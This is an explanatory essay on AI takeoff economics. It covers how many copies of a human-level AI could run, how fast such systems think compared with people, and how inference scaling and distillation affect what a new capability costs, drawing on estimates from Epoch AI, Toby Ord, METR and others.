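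The same commenter recalled a much higher estimate from 2022 by the writer Holden Karnofsky, who thought that the computing power needed to create the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. By the formula for language models, the compute used to train a model on 15 trillion tokens could run only about 140,000 copies for a year at ten tokens a second. For the training compute to run 300 million copies, the developer would have to train the model on about 2,000 times as much text. Karnofsky's estimate therefore implies that training human-level AI takes far more compute, relative to running it, than training today's language models does.

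### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

AI companies already run many copies of their own models to do research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An agent is a copy that can use tools such as a code editor and carry out a task in many steps. If they work around the clock, 30,000 agents put in as many hours as 90,000 people on eight-hour days.

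OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for each day of human work. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the researchers' working time. The ratio therefore at least tripled in about two and a half months, and no single model raised it from zero to that level.

These numbers are far below the millions that the hardware could support. A shortage of chips probably isn't the reason. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI imply that each H100-equivalent used to run models produces about 460 tokens a second. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents each used 278 tokens a second, they would need about 18,000 chips, which is less than 2% of the million or more that Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Its models may need several times as much compute as GPT-5, but even at ten times as much, the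 agents would use less than a fifth of Anthropic's chips.

People's attention is more likely to be the limit, because a researcher can supervise only so many agents that keep needing help. In over half of the successful OpenAI tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, a person had to intervene at least once, and very little of the agents' output went into high-level planning.

A system that could direct its own work would remove this limit, and its owner could then run as many copies for research as its spare chips allowed. The number of copies is more likely to start high this way than through the sudden discovery of idle hardware. But Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply, so a company that moved most of its chips to research would have to turn paying customers away. The need for supervision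 will also probably decline over several generations of models, and each researcher will manage more agents in the meantime.

### What another copy is worth

devrandom argues that copies of one model would work together better than people do. They have identical parameters, so any improvement to one can go to all of them, and each can understand what the others write. On this view, a million copies could amount to a "collective superintelligence", even if each was no cleverer than a person.

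Identical copies also make the same mistakes. If three people check a program and each independently misses one error in ten, only one error in a thousand will get past all three. If three copies of a model all miss the same tenth, one error in ten will get through, and adding more copies won't help.

Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes. A model's output contains some randomness, and copies with different instructions or documents will notice different things, so having a second copy check an answer catches some mistakes, though not those that come from a gap in their shared training. A company can reduce this problem by using other models as checkers or by training some copies to specialise, but it then loses part of the advantage devrandom describes, because an improvement to one specialist may not work for the others.

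Large numbers of copies are most valuable when the work divides into separate jobs. A million copies can answer a million letters in the time one copy takes to answer one, but they speed up a single project far less if some of its steps must be done in order. Suppose a research project takes one worker 100 days, including ten days of steps that must be done in order. If N workers share the rest equally, the project takes 10 + 90/N days. Ten workers finish in 19 days, a thousand in just over ten, and a million only about two hours sooner than a thousand.

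Anthropic has described a future in which 100-person companies do the work of 100,000 people, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But the company concedes that even self-improving AI couldn't find out any sooner what a drug does over decades of use.

AI research offers some evidence of how much the extra labour is worth. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much Anthropic's models were speeding up its own work, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main results. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration by October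 2026 to AI. Employees who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive.

The two figures aren't directly comparable. The 12 comes from informal polls and interviews about a recent model, while the 1.9 covers a whole year in which staff mostly used weaker models. People may also overestimate how much AI helps them. Still, one would expect a large gap if much of research consists of waiting for results and deciding what to try next.

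Estimates of how much labour it takes to double the pace of AI progress vary widely. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that progress would go twice as fast if everyone worked about five times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then seeing, which Redwood Research reads as about a 40-fold gain. Running copies in parallel would probably help less than either figure suggests, because making each worker faster also shortens the steps that can't be divided among workers. However, METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, so Anthropic may still gain a good deal from running more copies than it does now.

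## How much faster than people digital minds could think

Running more copies of an AI does little for a project whose steps have to follow one another, but running a copy faster shortens every step that consists of thinking. Estimates of how much faster than a person an AI could think range from about five times to a million times, mostly because people measure different things. Some compare transistors with neurons, some count the words a model writes per second, and some time how long a model takes to finish a job.

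### Neurons and transistors

The physical argument compares the speed of a brain's parts with the speed of a computer's. Bostrom makes it in *Superintelligence*, in a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the clock that paces a processor's operations ticks about two billion times a second, or ten million times as often. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second at most. Light, which can carry signals between processors, travels 2.5 million times as fast as that.

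Neurons are so slow that anything the brain does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred steps in a row. The brain compensates by doing a vast number of things at once, but Bostrom points out that many important algorithms don't divide up that way. Slow signals also limit a brain's size. For a signal to travel between any two parts and back within a hundredth of a second, the brain must be smaller than 0.11 cubic metres, whereas a computer whose parts communicate by light could be the size of a dwarf planet.

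In his book, Bostrom also imagines an emulated brain that runs 10,000 times faster than a living one. In one hour it would do more than a year's thinking, and it could do the thinking for a four-year doctorate in about three and a half hours. A five-second wait for somebody to answer a question would feel like 14 hours. According to *Superintelligence 5*, such a mind might cope with the slow outside world by living in a virtual one or by being very small.

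Much smaller differences in speed would matter too. Sotala (2012) points out in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that a mind only 10% faster than an equally skilled rival gains more than a month of extra thinking time every year.

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the comparison in 2025 in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if doing the work of one neural spike took 1,000 switches in a row, they write, an AI on current hardware could think 10,000 times faster than a person.

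They consider 1,000 steps generous, because it would mean that a spike's strength changes 999 times along its route, with each change depending on the one before and no way to skip any of them. Their calculation leaves out the work of deciding whether a neuron should fire, but they would be surprised if that needed well over a thousand steps in a row. They are estimating how fast physics allows human-style thinking to go on circuits designed for it, and say they aren't predicting what it takes to simulate a neuron in full.

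That claim seems reasonable, but it helps little in predicting the speed of the first human-level AI. That system will run on whatever chips its developer owns, and today's chips are very different from a brain built out of hard-wired transistors.

### Twenty milliseconds per token

The forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argues that a chip's clock ticks far faster than the chip completes any useful step of an AI's thinking. For example, the clock on Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip, ticks 1.41 billion times a second. Fetching a number from the chip's nearest store of memory takes about 30 ticks, and fetching one from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Because of these and other delays, the chip needs at least 4.5 microseconds to multiply two matrices (grids of numbers), however small they are. The chip gets close to its full power only with large matrices,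 and then each multiplication takes about 100 microseconds.

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers, and each layer has to wait for the one below. A typical large model has around 100 layers with at least two matrix multiplications in each. The time for one token is therefore at least

100 microseconds × 200 = 20 milliseconds,

which gives 50 tokens a second. The clock ticks 28 million times while the model writes one token. In the same 20 milliseconds a neuron could fire about four times.

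The 100 microseconds reflects efficient use of hardware more than a physical limit. If an operator split the work among so many chips that each multiplication took only the minimum 4.5 microseconds, the 200 steps would take 0.9 milliseconds. The model could then write about 1,100 tokens a second, ignoring delays in passing numbers between chips, but most of the chips' computing capacity would go unused.

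The post instead recommends comparing how much arithmetic brains and models do. It puts the brain at 10^15 FLOP per second, and a language model of the time needed 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP per token. A brain's computing power could therefore run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, and the post concludes that there is "no meaningful sense" in which these models think faster than people. One commenter replied that 50 tokens a second comes to about 18,000 lines of code an hour, easily a hundred times what a programmer writes. The author answered that speed means little without quality, since judged on speed alone, a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4.

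That answer is fair for GPT-4, but it is no longer convincing once an AI can do a person's work. If the quality is equal, an employer would want to compare how long each takes.

One commenter proposed a purpose-built machine with a separate multiplying circuit for each of a model's 175 billion parameters. It would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100 and might run a million times faster than a brain. Another commenter objected that a single chip holding a much larger model would be over a kilometre across, and that the time light takes to cross it would limit its clock to about 300,000 ticks a second. The proposer would have used some 10,000 separate chips with optical links, but conceded that nobody will build such a machine, because owners earn more from slower machines that share their hardware among many jobs. For the first human-level AI, this economic constraint probably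 matters more than the speed of light.

### Moving numbers between memory and processor

Chips also need time to fetch a model's parameters from memory, and they must fetch them all again for each new token. An H100 chip can read about 3.6 trillion bytes a second, according to *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. A model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each takes up 70 billion bytes, so one H100 can read it about 51 times a second. Each copy of the model on that chip can therefore write at most about 51 tokens a second, even if the arithmetic takes no time.

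Batching, or running many copies in step, raises total output but slows each copy down, because the chip also has to read every copy's cache.

Splitting a single copy of the model among several chips makes it faster, since each chip reads only its share. Eight H100s could in principle read the 70-billion-parameter model about 410 times a second. But the chips must combine their results after every layer. Cerebras (2026), which makes chips for fast inference, explains that each extra chip slows this exchange and leaves less work to divide. Past a certain point, adding chips slows the model down.

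Manufacturers normally cut a silicon wafer into many chips. Cerebras keeps the wafer whole and puts 44 gigabytes of memory beside its 900,000 processor cores. The cores can read that memory nearly 6,000 times as fast as an H100 reads its own. A large model doesn't fit on one wafer, so the company spreads the model's layers across several wafers in order and passes only the intermediate results between them.

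### Human thought in tokens

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes that people think at 380 words a minute, which is about eight tokens a second. By that estimate, a model that writes 50 tokens a second is already about six times as fast as a person, token for token.

The fastest services of 2026 are much faster than this. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable released model, could write up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, up to 14 times as fast as its standard service. The standard speed must therefore be about 54 tokens a second, close to the figure calculated for the A100. In May, VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* (2026) reported 981 tokens a second for Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The benchmarking firm Artificial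 Analysis verified that figure. Cerebras's service was 6.7 times as fast as the next provider, which used ordinary GPUs (the kind of chip Nvidia sells), and 23 times as fast as the median.

| Model and service | Tokens a second | Against human thought |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, median provider | 43 | 5 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 54 | 6 times |
| Kimi K2.6, fastest GPU provider | 146 | 18 times |
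| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 750 | 90 times |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 120 times |
| gpt-oss-120B, a smaller OpenAI model, on Cerebras | 3,000 | 360 times |

The figure for the smaller OpenAI model is Cerebras' own claim, and 750 is Ultrafast's maximum, so typical speeds may be lower.

Even the highest figure in the table is far below 10,000. The figures also overstate how quickly the models get work done, because the models use more tokens than people do. If GPT-5.6 Sol needs the 100,000 to one million tokens that GPT-5 used for an hour of human software work, and has to write them one after another, the standard service would take between half an hour and five hours, and Ultrafast between two and 22 minutes. So a model that writes 90 times as fast as a person thinks would finish the work perhaps 3 to 27 times as fast as the person. At standard speed, it might well be slower than the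 person.

The first human-level system could be slower still. The long reasoning that would probably limit how many copies could run would also slow each copy down. Suppose the system needs 10,000 tokens for every second of human work, about a thousand times as many as a person would use. At 750 tokens a second, an hour of human work would take it about 13 hours. It could save time by following several lines of reasoning at once, but only if those lines didn't depend on each other's results.

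Chess suggests that the first human-level AI could think slowly. In the discussion of clock speeds, one commenter said that whenever people have got AI to do a task at all, it has done the task far faster than they can. The post's author replied that in 1997, programs on home computers could play like the best humans if they had far more time to think, but people didn't count that as success. Others doubted that extra time would have helped so much, since home computers had little memory and strong human players search more cleverly. If people call an AI human-level only once it works at a practical speed, such systems will seem to have been fast from the start, even if slower versions came earlier.

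An AI's speed doesn't seem to depend much on whether it has reached human level, either. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, recalls demonstrating a 70-billion-parameter model on Cerebras hardware at 2,000 tokens a second in October 2024, nearly two years before OpenAI offered its best model at 750. Fast hardware already exists, so the systems that come just before the first human-level one can use it too. If the human-level system is larger than those earlier ones, it will probably write more slowly on the same hardware.

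### Fewer copies at higher speed

The owner of a fixed set of chips can run many slow copies of a model or a few fast ones. Dean calculates this tradeoff for 1,000 chips of a kind he expected a leading AI company to have in 2027. Each chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory (a terabyte is a trillion bytes) and can read 720 terabytes a second. The model has ten trillion parameters of half a byte each, so it takes up five terabytes.

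To run as many copies as possible, the owner puts the whole model on every chip. With some memory set aside for other uses, each chip has 11 terabytes left for the copies' caches, enough for 440 copies that each keep track of 20,000 tokens. To produce one token for every copy, the chip reads the model and all the caches, 16 terabytes in total, which it can do 45 times a second. The 1,000 chips therefore run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each.

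To get high speed, the owner spreads each model over ten chips and runs only ten copies on them. Together the chips read 7,200 terabytes a second, and with so few caches, the chips read only about 5.3 terabytes per token. Across all the owner's chips, this gives 1,000 copies, each producing about 1,350 tokens a second.

| Arrangement of the 1,000 chips | Copies | Tokens a second each | Total tokens a second |
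|---|---|---|---|
| One chip per model, memory full | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| Ten chips per model, 100 copies on each | 10,000 | 960 | 9.6 million |
| Ten chips per model, ten copies on each | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

Each copy runs 30 times as fast in the fastest arrangement as in the slowest, but total output falls to about a fifteenth. Output falls because each reading of the five-terabyte model serves ten copies instead of 440.

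Dean works out the arithmetic for the two extremes and plots a range of choices between them. The middle row, calculated from his assumptions, looks like a much better tradeoff than the fastest arrangement, with 21 times the speed of the slow arrangement and half its output. On long jobs, even the small batches lose less output than they seem to. If each copy had to keep track of 200,000 tokens, the slow arrangement would have room for only 44,000 copies, while the fast one would still run its 1,000, at 960 tokens a second. The fast arrangement would then produce about half as much as the slow one, instead of one-fifteenth.

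The estimate for the slow arrangement is probably too optimistic as well, since Dean counts only the time that chips spend reading memory. At two operations per parameter, 19.8 million tokens a second would require 4 × 10^20 FLOP per second, four times as much as the 1,000 chips can do at the usual 16-bit precision. To reach that rate, they would have to use shorter numbers, do arithmetic four times as fast as at 16 bits, and waste none of that capacity. Dean also assumes that links between the ten chips cause no delay, which overstates the speed of the fast arrangements.

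For the AI 2027 scenario, Dean guessed that the leading company would split the difference. He projected about 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in early 2027, rising to 600,000 copies at 430 by the end of the year, on 6% of the company's compute. By Epoch AI's measure of human thought, that is 28 to 52 times human speed. (His summary has a more dramatic figure of a million copies at 500 words a second, which he calls 50 times human speed because he takes people to think at ten words a second.)

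These numbers are a forecast from April 2025 that assumed a chip nobody had built and a model that would shrink to a fifth of its size during 2027 while becoming far more capable. The speed no longer looks far-fetched, since GPT-5.6 Sol can already write at up to 750 tokens a second for a small group of customers. Running hundreds of thousands of copies that fast would take much more computing capacity, and OpenAI says it will widen access only as capacity grows.

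An owner would often have good reason to run fewer copies at higher speed. Katja Grace notes in *Superintelligence 5* that someone who thought ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in about a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. A fast mind can also do the jobs of several slow ones in turn, without explaining anything to colleagues. Grace's main exception is that a group may bring more varied knowledge and approaches. Copies of one model vary less than people do, which strengthens the case for speed. Dean expects AI companies to move towards fewer, faster copies in 2028, once additional researchers add little.

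Customers already pay extra for faster AI. Willison reports that in February 2026 Anthropic charged six times its normal price for a faster version of Claude Opus 4.6.

### Jobs that have to wait

A fast mind still has to wait for people to answer, machines to run and experiments to finish. Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains from extra processors, gives the effect of such waiting. If a fraction *f* of a job speeds up *n* times and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

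1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

Suppose thinking takes up 80% of a project's time and an AI does it 50 times as fast. The thinking then takes 1.6% of the original time and the other 20% doesn't change, so the whole project takes 21.6% of the original time, which makes it about 4.6 times as fast.

| Share of the job that speeds up | Thinking 10 times as fast | 50 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
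| 80% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 14.5 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 34 | 99 |

For most jobs, then, it hardly matters whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right about a speedup of 10,000 times over people. If a fifth of the job can't speed up, a mind that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person needs only about 7% less time than one that thinks 50 times as fast. The dispute about top speeds matters mainly for work that is almost pure thought, such as mathematics or some kinds of programming.

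Cerebras measured how much faster GPT-5.6 Sol finishes tasks when it writes tokens faster. The Ultrafast service writes up to 14 times as fast as the standard service, but it finished legal, financial and engineering tasks from GDPval, a test built on professional work, only 5.6 times as fast. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems where the model spends most of its time reasoning, it was 6.9 times as fast. If Ultrafast wrote 14 times as fast throughout, Amdahl's law implies that about 12% of the original time on the GDPval tasks went on something other than writing tokens, such as running tools. In that case, even writing tokens instantly would make these tasks only about nine times as fast. The true share may be below 12%, because 14 is the maximum speed-up and the average was probably lower.

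Cerebras, which sells the hardware, compared an AI with a faster version of the same AI, so its test doesn't show how either compares with a person. The test probably also understates the time spent waiting in ordinary work, since nobody had to approve anything halfway through a task.

At OpenAI, research staff often start a batch of experiments in the evening and check the results the next morning. With Ultrafast, the company says, they can go through several rounds in one working day. This gain is large, though presumably smaller than the 14-fold gain in writing speed. Other work would gain less. A participant in the clock-speed discussion noted that a robot's limbs can't move a million times faster just because its brain thinks that much faster, and that research runs into physical limits at much lower speeds.

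Amdahl's formula treats the job as fixed, but people change how they work when one part of it becomes faster. Sotala cites a reply to Amdahl by the computer scientist John Gustafson, who observed that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. While an experiment runs, a fast AI could likewise analyse earlier results and compare thousands of designs for the next one. It might then need fewer experiments and so spend less time waiting for results.

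An AI's speed of thought also matters more as people hand over more of a job. Suppose an AI thinks 50 times as fast as a person but can do only half of a project, because staff have to check its work and make the decisions. The project runs about twice as fast as it would with people alone. If the next system thinks at the same speed but can do 95% of the project, the project runs 14.5 times as fast. Speed that made little difference while people did much of the work would suddenly make a large one, much as the aeroplane's speed didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until it could fly far enough.

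This seems the most likely way for speed to produce a high start. It requires only a system that takes over most of the remaining human steps at once, without faster hardware or a leap in intelligence. If successive models take over a few steps each, the gain arrives in stages. Raising the automated share from 50% to 80% would increase the project's speed from 2.0 to 4.6 times, and further automation would then increase it to 14.5 times.

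### Speed and intelligence

A mind can think faster than a person without being cleverer. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter examines the difference by imagining an agent in an environment and speeding up one or the other.

If an agent and its environment both run twice as fast, nothing changes between them. People in a simulated world couldn't tell if the whole simulation sped up, unless they could observe the world outside it. If only the environment speeds up, the agent gets more information before each decision but has less time to think about it. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation, which should improve its decisions. But it also gets less new information per hour of its own thinking, and Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with a limited amount of information.

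A human-level AI running at 50 times human speed would have 50 hours to think for every hour that passed in the laboratory. That would help it plan the next experiment and catch its own mistakes, but after a while it would need the next result more than another hour of thought.

Some problems also have a best answer that further thought can't improve. Hutter's simplest example is noughts and crosses, where anyone can learn a perfect strategy and a faster player gains nothing. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it would take far more computing than anyone can do, so extra speed still improves play. He thinks most realistic problems are more complex than either game, and he doubts that people are close to the upper limit of intelligence, though he can't rule it out.

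Speed also doesn't explain the differences in intelligence between species. Hutter notes that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. By that reasoning, an AI that thought like an average office worker at 10,000 times the speed might still never find an idea that needs a better kind of mind. Yet he finds it hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence, because many AI programs give better answers with more computing power, up to some limit.

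Speed and capability are also hard to separate in today's language models. Their answers often improve when they reason for longer, so a faster machine can produce the same answer sooner or a better one in the same time. A million tokens of reasoning take GPT-5.6 Sol about five hours at standard speed and 22 minutes on Ultrafast. An engineer repairing a failed system may be able to wait 22 minutes but not five hours, so the faster service would be more capable for that engineer, even though both run the same model.

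## What a new capability costs when it first appears

An employer pays $50 to $100 for an hour of a software engineer's work. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour-long debugging task for $1 to $10, at $10 per million tokens. If the first human-level system worked at such prices, its owner could immediately undercut most office workers. But GPT-5 wasn't the first model that could do hour-long programming tasks, and the first system to reach a new level may cost far more than those that match it later. The cost of using it depends largely on whether its developer pays for the ability once, in training, or every time the system works.

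### Paying at every use

In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. This made inference scaling, which means using more compute on each task, prominent. The model's score on AIME, a hard mathematics contest, rose with the compute OpenAI used to train it to reason and with the compute it used on each problem.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Toby Ord considers what happens if a developer reaches human-level AI by spending 100 times as much compute on every task. The chips that trained the model could then do only 1% as many tasks at once, and each task would cost up to 100 times as much.

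Ord therefore thinks there may be a period when human-level AI exists but costs more than people who can do the same work. Safety researchers could study it, and governments could see it demonstrated, before it had much effect on society. If the system were cheap, there would be no such period, because its owner could use it at a large profit right away.

He also gives a rule of thumb for how much ability the extra compute buys. It takes pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, as the yardstick, and counts compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

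effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Take a model that used 10^24 FLOP in pre-training, and let it spend 10,000 times the normal compute on a task. That is four orders of magnitude of inference, which count as 2.8. The model should then perform like one with 10^26.8 FLOP of pre-training, about 630 times as much as it had. (Ord rounds this to 10^27.)

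Applying the rule to Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5, including its estimate of seven million digital workers, gives a rough idea of the price:

| Compute per task, against GPT-5 | Pre-training that would help as much | Digital workers on the same chips | Cost of an hour's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 7 million | $1–10 |
| 10 times | 5 times | 700,000 | $10–100 |
| 100 times | 25 times | 70,000 | $100–1,000 |
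| 10,000 times | 630 times | 700 | $10,000–100,000 |

If human level required 100 times GPT-5's compute per task, the AI would cost at least as much as the engineer.

Ord's figure of 1% needs a small correction because, as he explains in an appendix, more pre-training also increases the compute needed to run a model. With 25 times the training compute, the model would typically be five times as large and use five times as much compute per token. On the same chips, inference scaling would therefore allow about a twentieth as many copies as extra pre-training, rather than a hundredth. However, a developer that did the bigger training run in the same time would own 25 times as many chips, so it could run 500 times as many copies as the developer that relied on inference.

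### Limits on what extra reasoning can buy

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, written that October for GovAI, an AI policy research group, Ord (2025) revised the argument. He dropped the formula and wrote that ten times the inference can be worth 3 to 10 times the pre-training, and that the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. By that range, 10,000 times the inference is worth about 100 to 10,000 times the pre-training, or much less if the gains have already leveled off.

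The levelling off weakens the case that a new capability will be expensive to use when it first appears. If no amount of reasoning can produce an ability, it has to come from training, and it might then be fairly cheap to use.

Ord also points out that the owner could slow the copies down instead of running fewer of them. If AI would work at Amodei's figure of 10 to 100 times human speed, a hundredfold slowdown would leave it no faster than a person. The total work per day would be the same either way.

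A system that is expensive to run could still do harm. A thief who stole the model's parameters would have to pay for inference, which makes the theft less worthwhile for anyone who wants to run the model on a large scale. But someone who needs only a few answers, for instance about chemical or biological weapons, could afford to pay a lot for each.

The same is true of a developer that wants to show what its model can do. Ord gives rough numbers for a model like GPT-4: ten trillion tokens of training text and 1,000 tokens per answer. Running the model would use more total compute than pre-training only after about ten billion answers. The developer could let the model write trillions of tokens on a single question without noticeably affecting its compute budget. So the first human-level result in some field could come from one very large run, long before the developer could offer the same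 ability to customers. The date of "the first human-level AI" therefore depends partly on how much its developer is willing to spend on one task.

For everyday use, developers have good reason to shift compute from inference to training. When most of a company's compute goes to serving users, ten times as much inference per answer raises its total compute nearly tenfold, while ten times as much pre-training raises it only about threefold, because the model becomes only about three times larger.

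### Turning slow reasoning into quick answers

Ord himself gives the main argument against his case. A developer can let a model reason at great expense, then train a new model to reach the same answers without the reasoning. Engineers call this distillation. The developer then bears the expense in training, and many copies of the finished model can again run cheaply.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way in 2017. It started as a neural network with random parameters. For any position on the board, the network estimated how likely a skilled player was to choose each move and how likely the player whose turn it was would be to win. The network alone could choose a move in a single pass, much as a person plays by instinct.

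To get better moves than the network chose on its own, DeepMind added a search program that looked many moves ahead. The search called the network thousands of times and used its estimates to decide which lines of play to explore. This amplified version played better but needed far more computing for each move. It played 25,000 games against itself, and DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search favoured and the winners of the games. The improved network made the search better, the better search produced better games for training, and the cycle repeated.

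After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games. Ord calculates that this amounted to about 1,160 rounds of amplifying and distilling.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, with search | 3,739 |
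| Best human players | Low 3,000s |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

The network had learned to play at a professional's level with one pass per move, without looking ahead. Distillation can therefore cut the computation an ability requires by a factor of thousands. But the version with search passed the best human players within a day and a half of training, while the network alone had only roughly caught up with them when training ended. The network alone never reached the highest level of play. By the Elo formula, it could expect to win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search.

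Ord suggests that developers could do the same with language models. They would take a model such as GPT-4o, have it reason at length as o1 does, train a new model to give the resulting answers directly, and repeat. Each round might take much less time than a new pre-training run. He also describes a more modest use, in which an expensive reasoning model writes many proofs and programs, and the developer adds those that pass tests to the next model's training text.

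If the loop worked, a company could complete many rounds before releasing anything. Its staff would have seen the slow, costly versions, but the public would see a high start, going straight from the old model to a much better one that was cheap to run. Ord warns of "a more abrupt shock to the world" in his essay for Forethought.

Ord isn't sure that the loop would work. It could stop improving after a few rounds, or need a larger model each time. Go also has a clear winner at the end of every game, whereas most office work has no such test, and he thinks the method might succeed only in fields like mathematics and coding. By October 2025 he had not seen any AI company use it successfully for language models. (A simpler kind of training also gave him reason for doubt. The AI company xAI reportedly spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on pre-training,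 and Ord thought the model hadn't improved much as a result.)

### The price of breaking records

The best models of 2025 cost more to run than earlier ones, so developers had not moved most of the cost into training by then.

An early and extreme case was a preview of o3, the successor to o1. OpenAI tested it in December 2024 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people. In its most expensive setting, it cost about $3,000 per puzzle, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026). That would pay for 25 hours of an engineer's work at $120 an hour. The o3 preview scored 88%, while o1 had scored 32% at best. Ord notes that o3 used 10,000 times as much compute in this test as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model, and its performance had still not levelled off.

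To look for a general trend, Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running models on graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), competition mathematics (AIME) and real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified). They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the price per token, taken from archived price lists for April 2024 to November 2025. The cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the test. Tokens generally got cheaper over the period, as did reaching any given score, but the record-setting models were larger and reasoned for longer.

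The range is wide because only five to seven models set records on each test. The rise also started from a low base. Some models cost thousands of dollars to run on SWE-bench Verified, but that test has about 500 problems, so even for these models the cost was only around $2 to $20 a problem.

Higher spending mattered much more on some tests than on others. Gundlach and colleagues find that the best scores on the science questions rose about twice as fast as cost-adjusted ones, but on mathematics and software they rose only 12% to 14% faster. The smaller gap is surprising at first, because extra reasoning helps most in mathematics and programming. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers improved these skills through reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly raise the cost of each answer. That would fit Ord's counter-argument, since a computer can check a sum or test a program,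 and developers can train a model on the successful attempts.

But the evidence for this is limited. The software comparison uses only 13 data points, and among the seven models that set records on the science questions, adjusting for cost did not change the trend. With so few models, it is hard to separate the effect of higher spending from that of time.

### An hour of work, priced

The cost of a test is hard to compare with a wage. Ord made a more direct comparison in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Ord asked what a model costs on tasks of that length for each hour the work would take a human.

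METR had published a chart of how each model's horizon rose with the money spent on a task. Ord drew lines of constant hourly cost across it to find where each model was cheapest. He couldn't use METR's total spending for this, because METR lets models keep working until more compute clearly stops helping, and sometimes long after. At their cheapest, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost 40 cents an hour and o3 cost $40, compared with $120 for a human engineer.

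Those low prices apply only to tasks that are fairly easy for the model. Grok 4's rate rose from 40 cents to $13 an hour by the time its horizon stopped growing. Converting Ord's hourly rates into the cost of a single attempt shows how steep the rise can be:

| Model and length of task | Cost of one attempt | Engineer at $120 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 45 minutes | $10 | $90 |
| GPT-5, two hours | $240 | $240 |
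| o3, 90 minutes | $525 | $180 |

GPT-5's two-hour task is less than three times as long as its 45-minute task but costs about 25 times as much. The model also fails half the time. Even if an employer could spot every failure for free and each retry were as likely to succeed as the first try, a completed task would cost on average twice the figure in the table.

This largely reconciles Ord's figures with Epoch AI's. His figure of $10 for a 45-minute task is close to the top of Epoch AI's range for an hour of debugging. GPT-5 was cheap for work well within its ability but cost about as much as a person for the longest tasks it could do.

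The models on the chart with longer horizons also cost more per hour. If that continues, the first AI to do a month of an engineer's work could cost much more per hour than the first to do a day of it, and businesses would have to wait for the price to fall. Ord calls this "moderate evidence". The chart covers only a few models, and METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of o1. He suspects these estimates were several times too high. If GPT-5's true cost was a third of the figure on the chart, it could attempt the two-hour task for $80, well below the engineer's wage.

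A commenter in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* doubts that rising costs matter so much, because a task that takes twice as long may be worth more than twice as much. That could justify a higher price for work that few people can do. But an employer who can hire an engineer for $240 has no reason to pay $500 for an AI to do the same job, however valuable it is.

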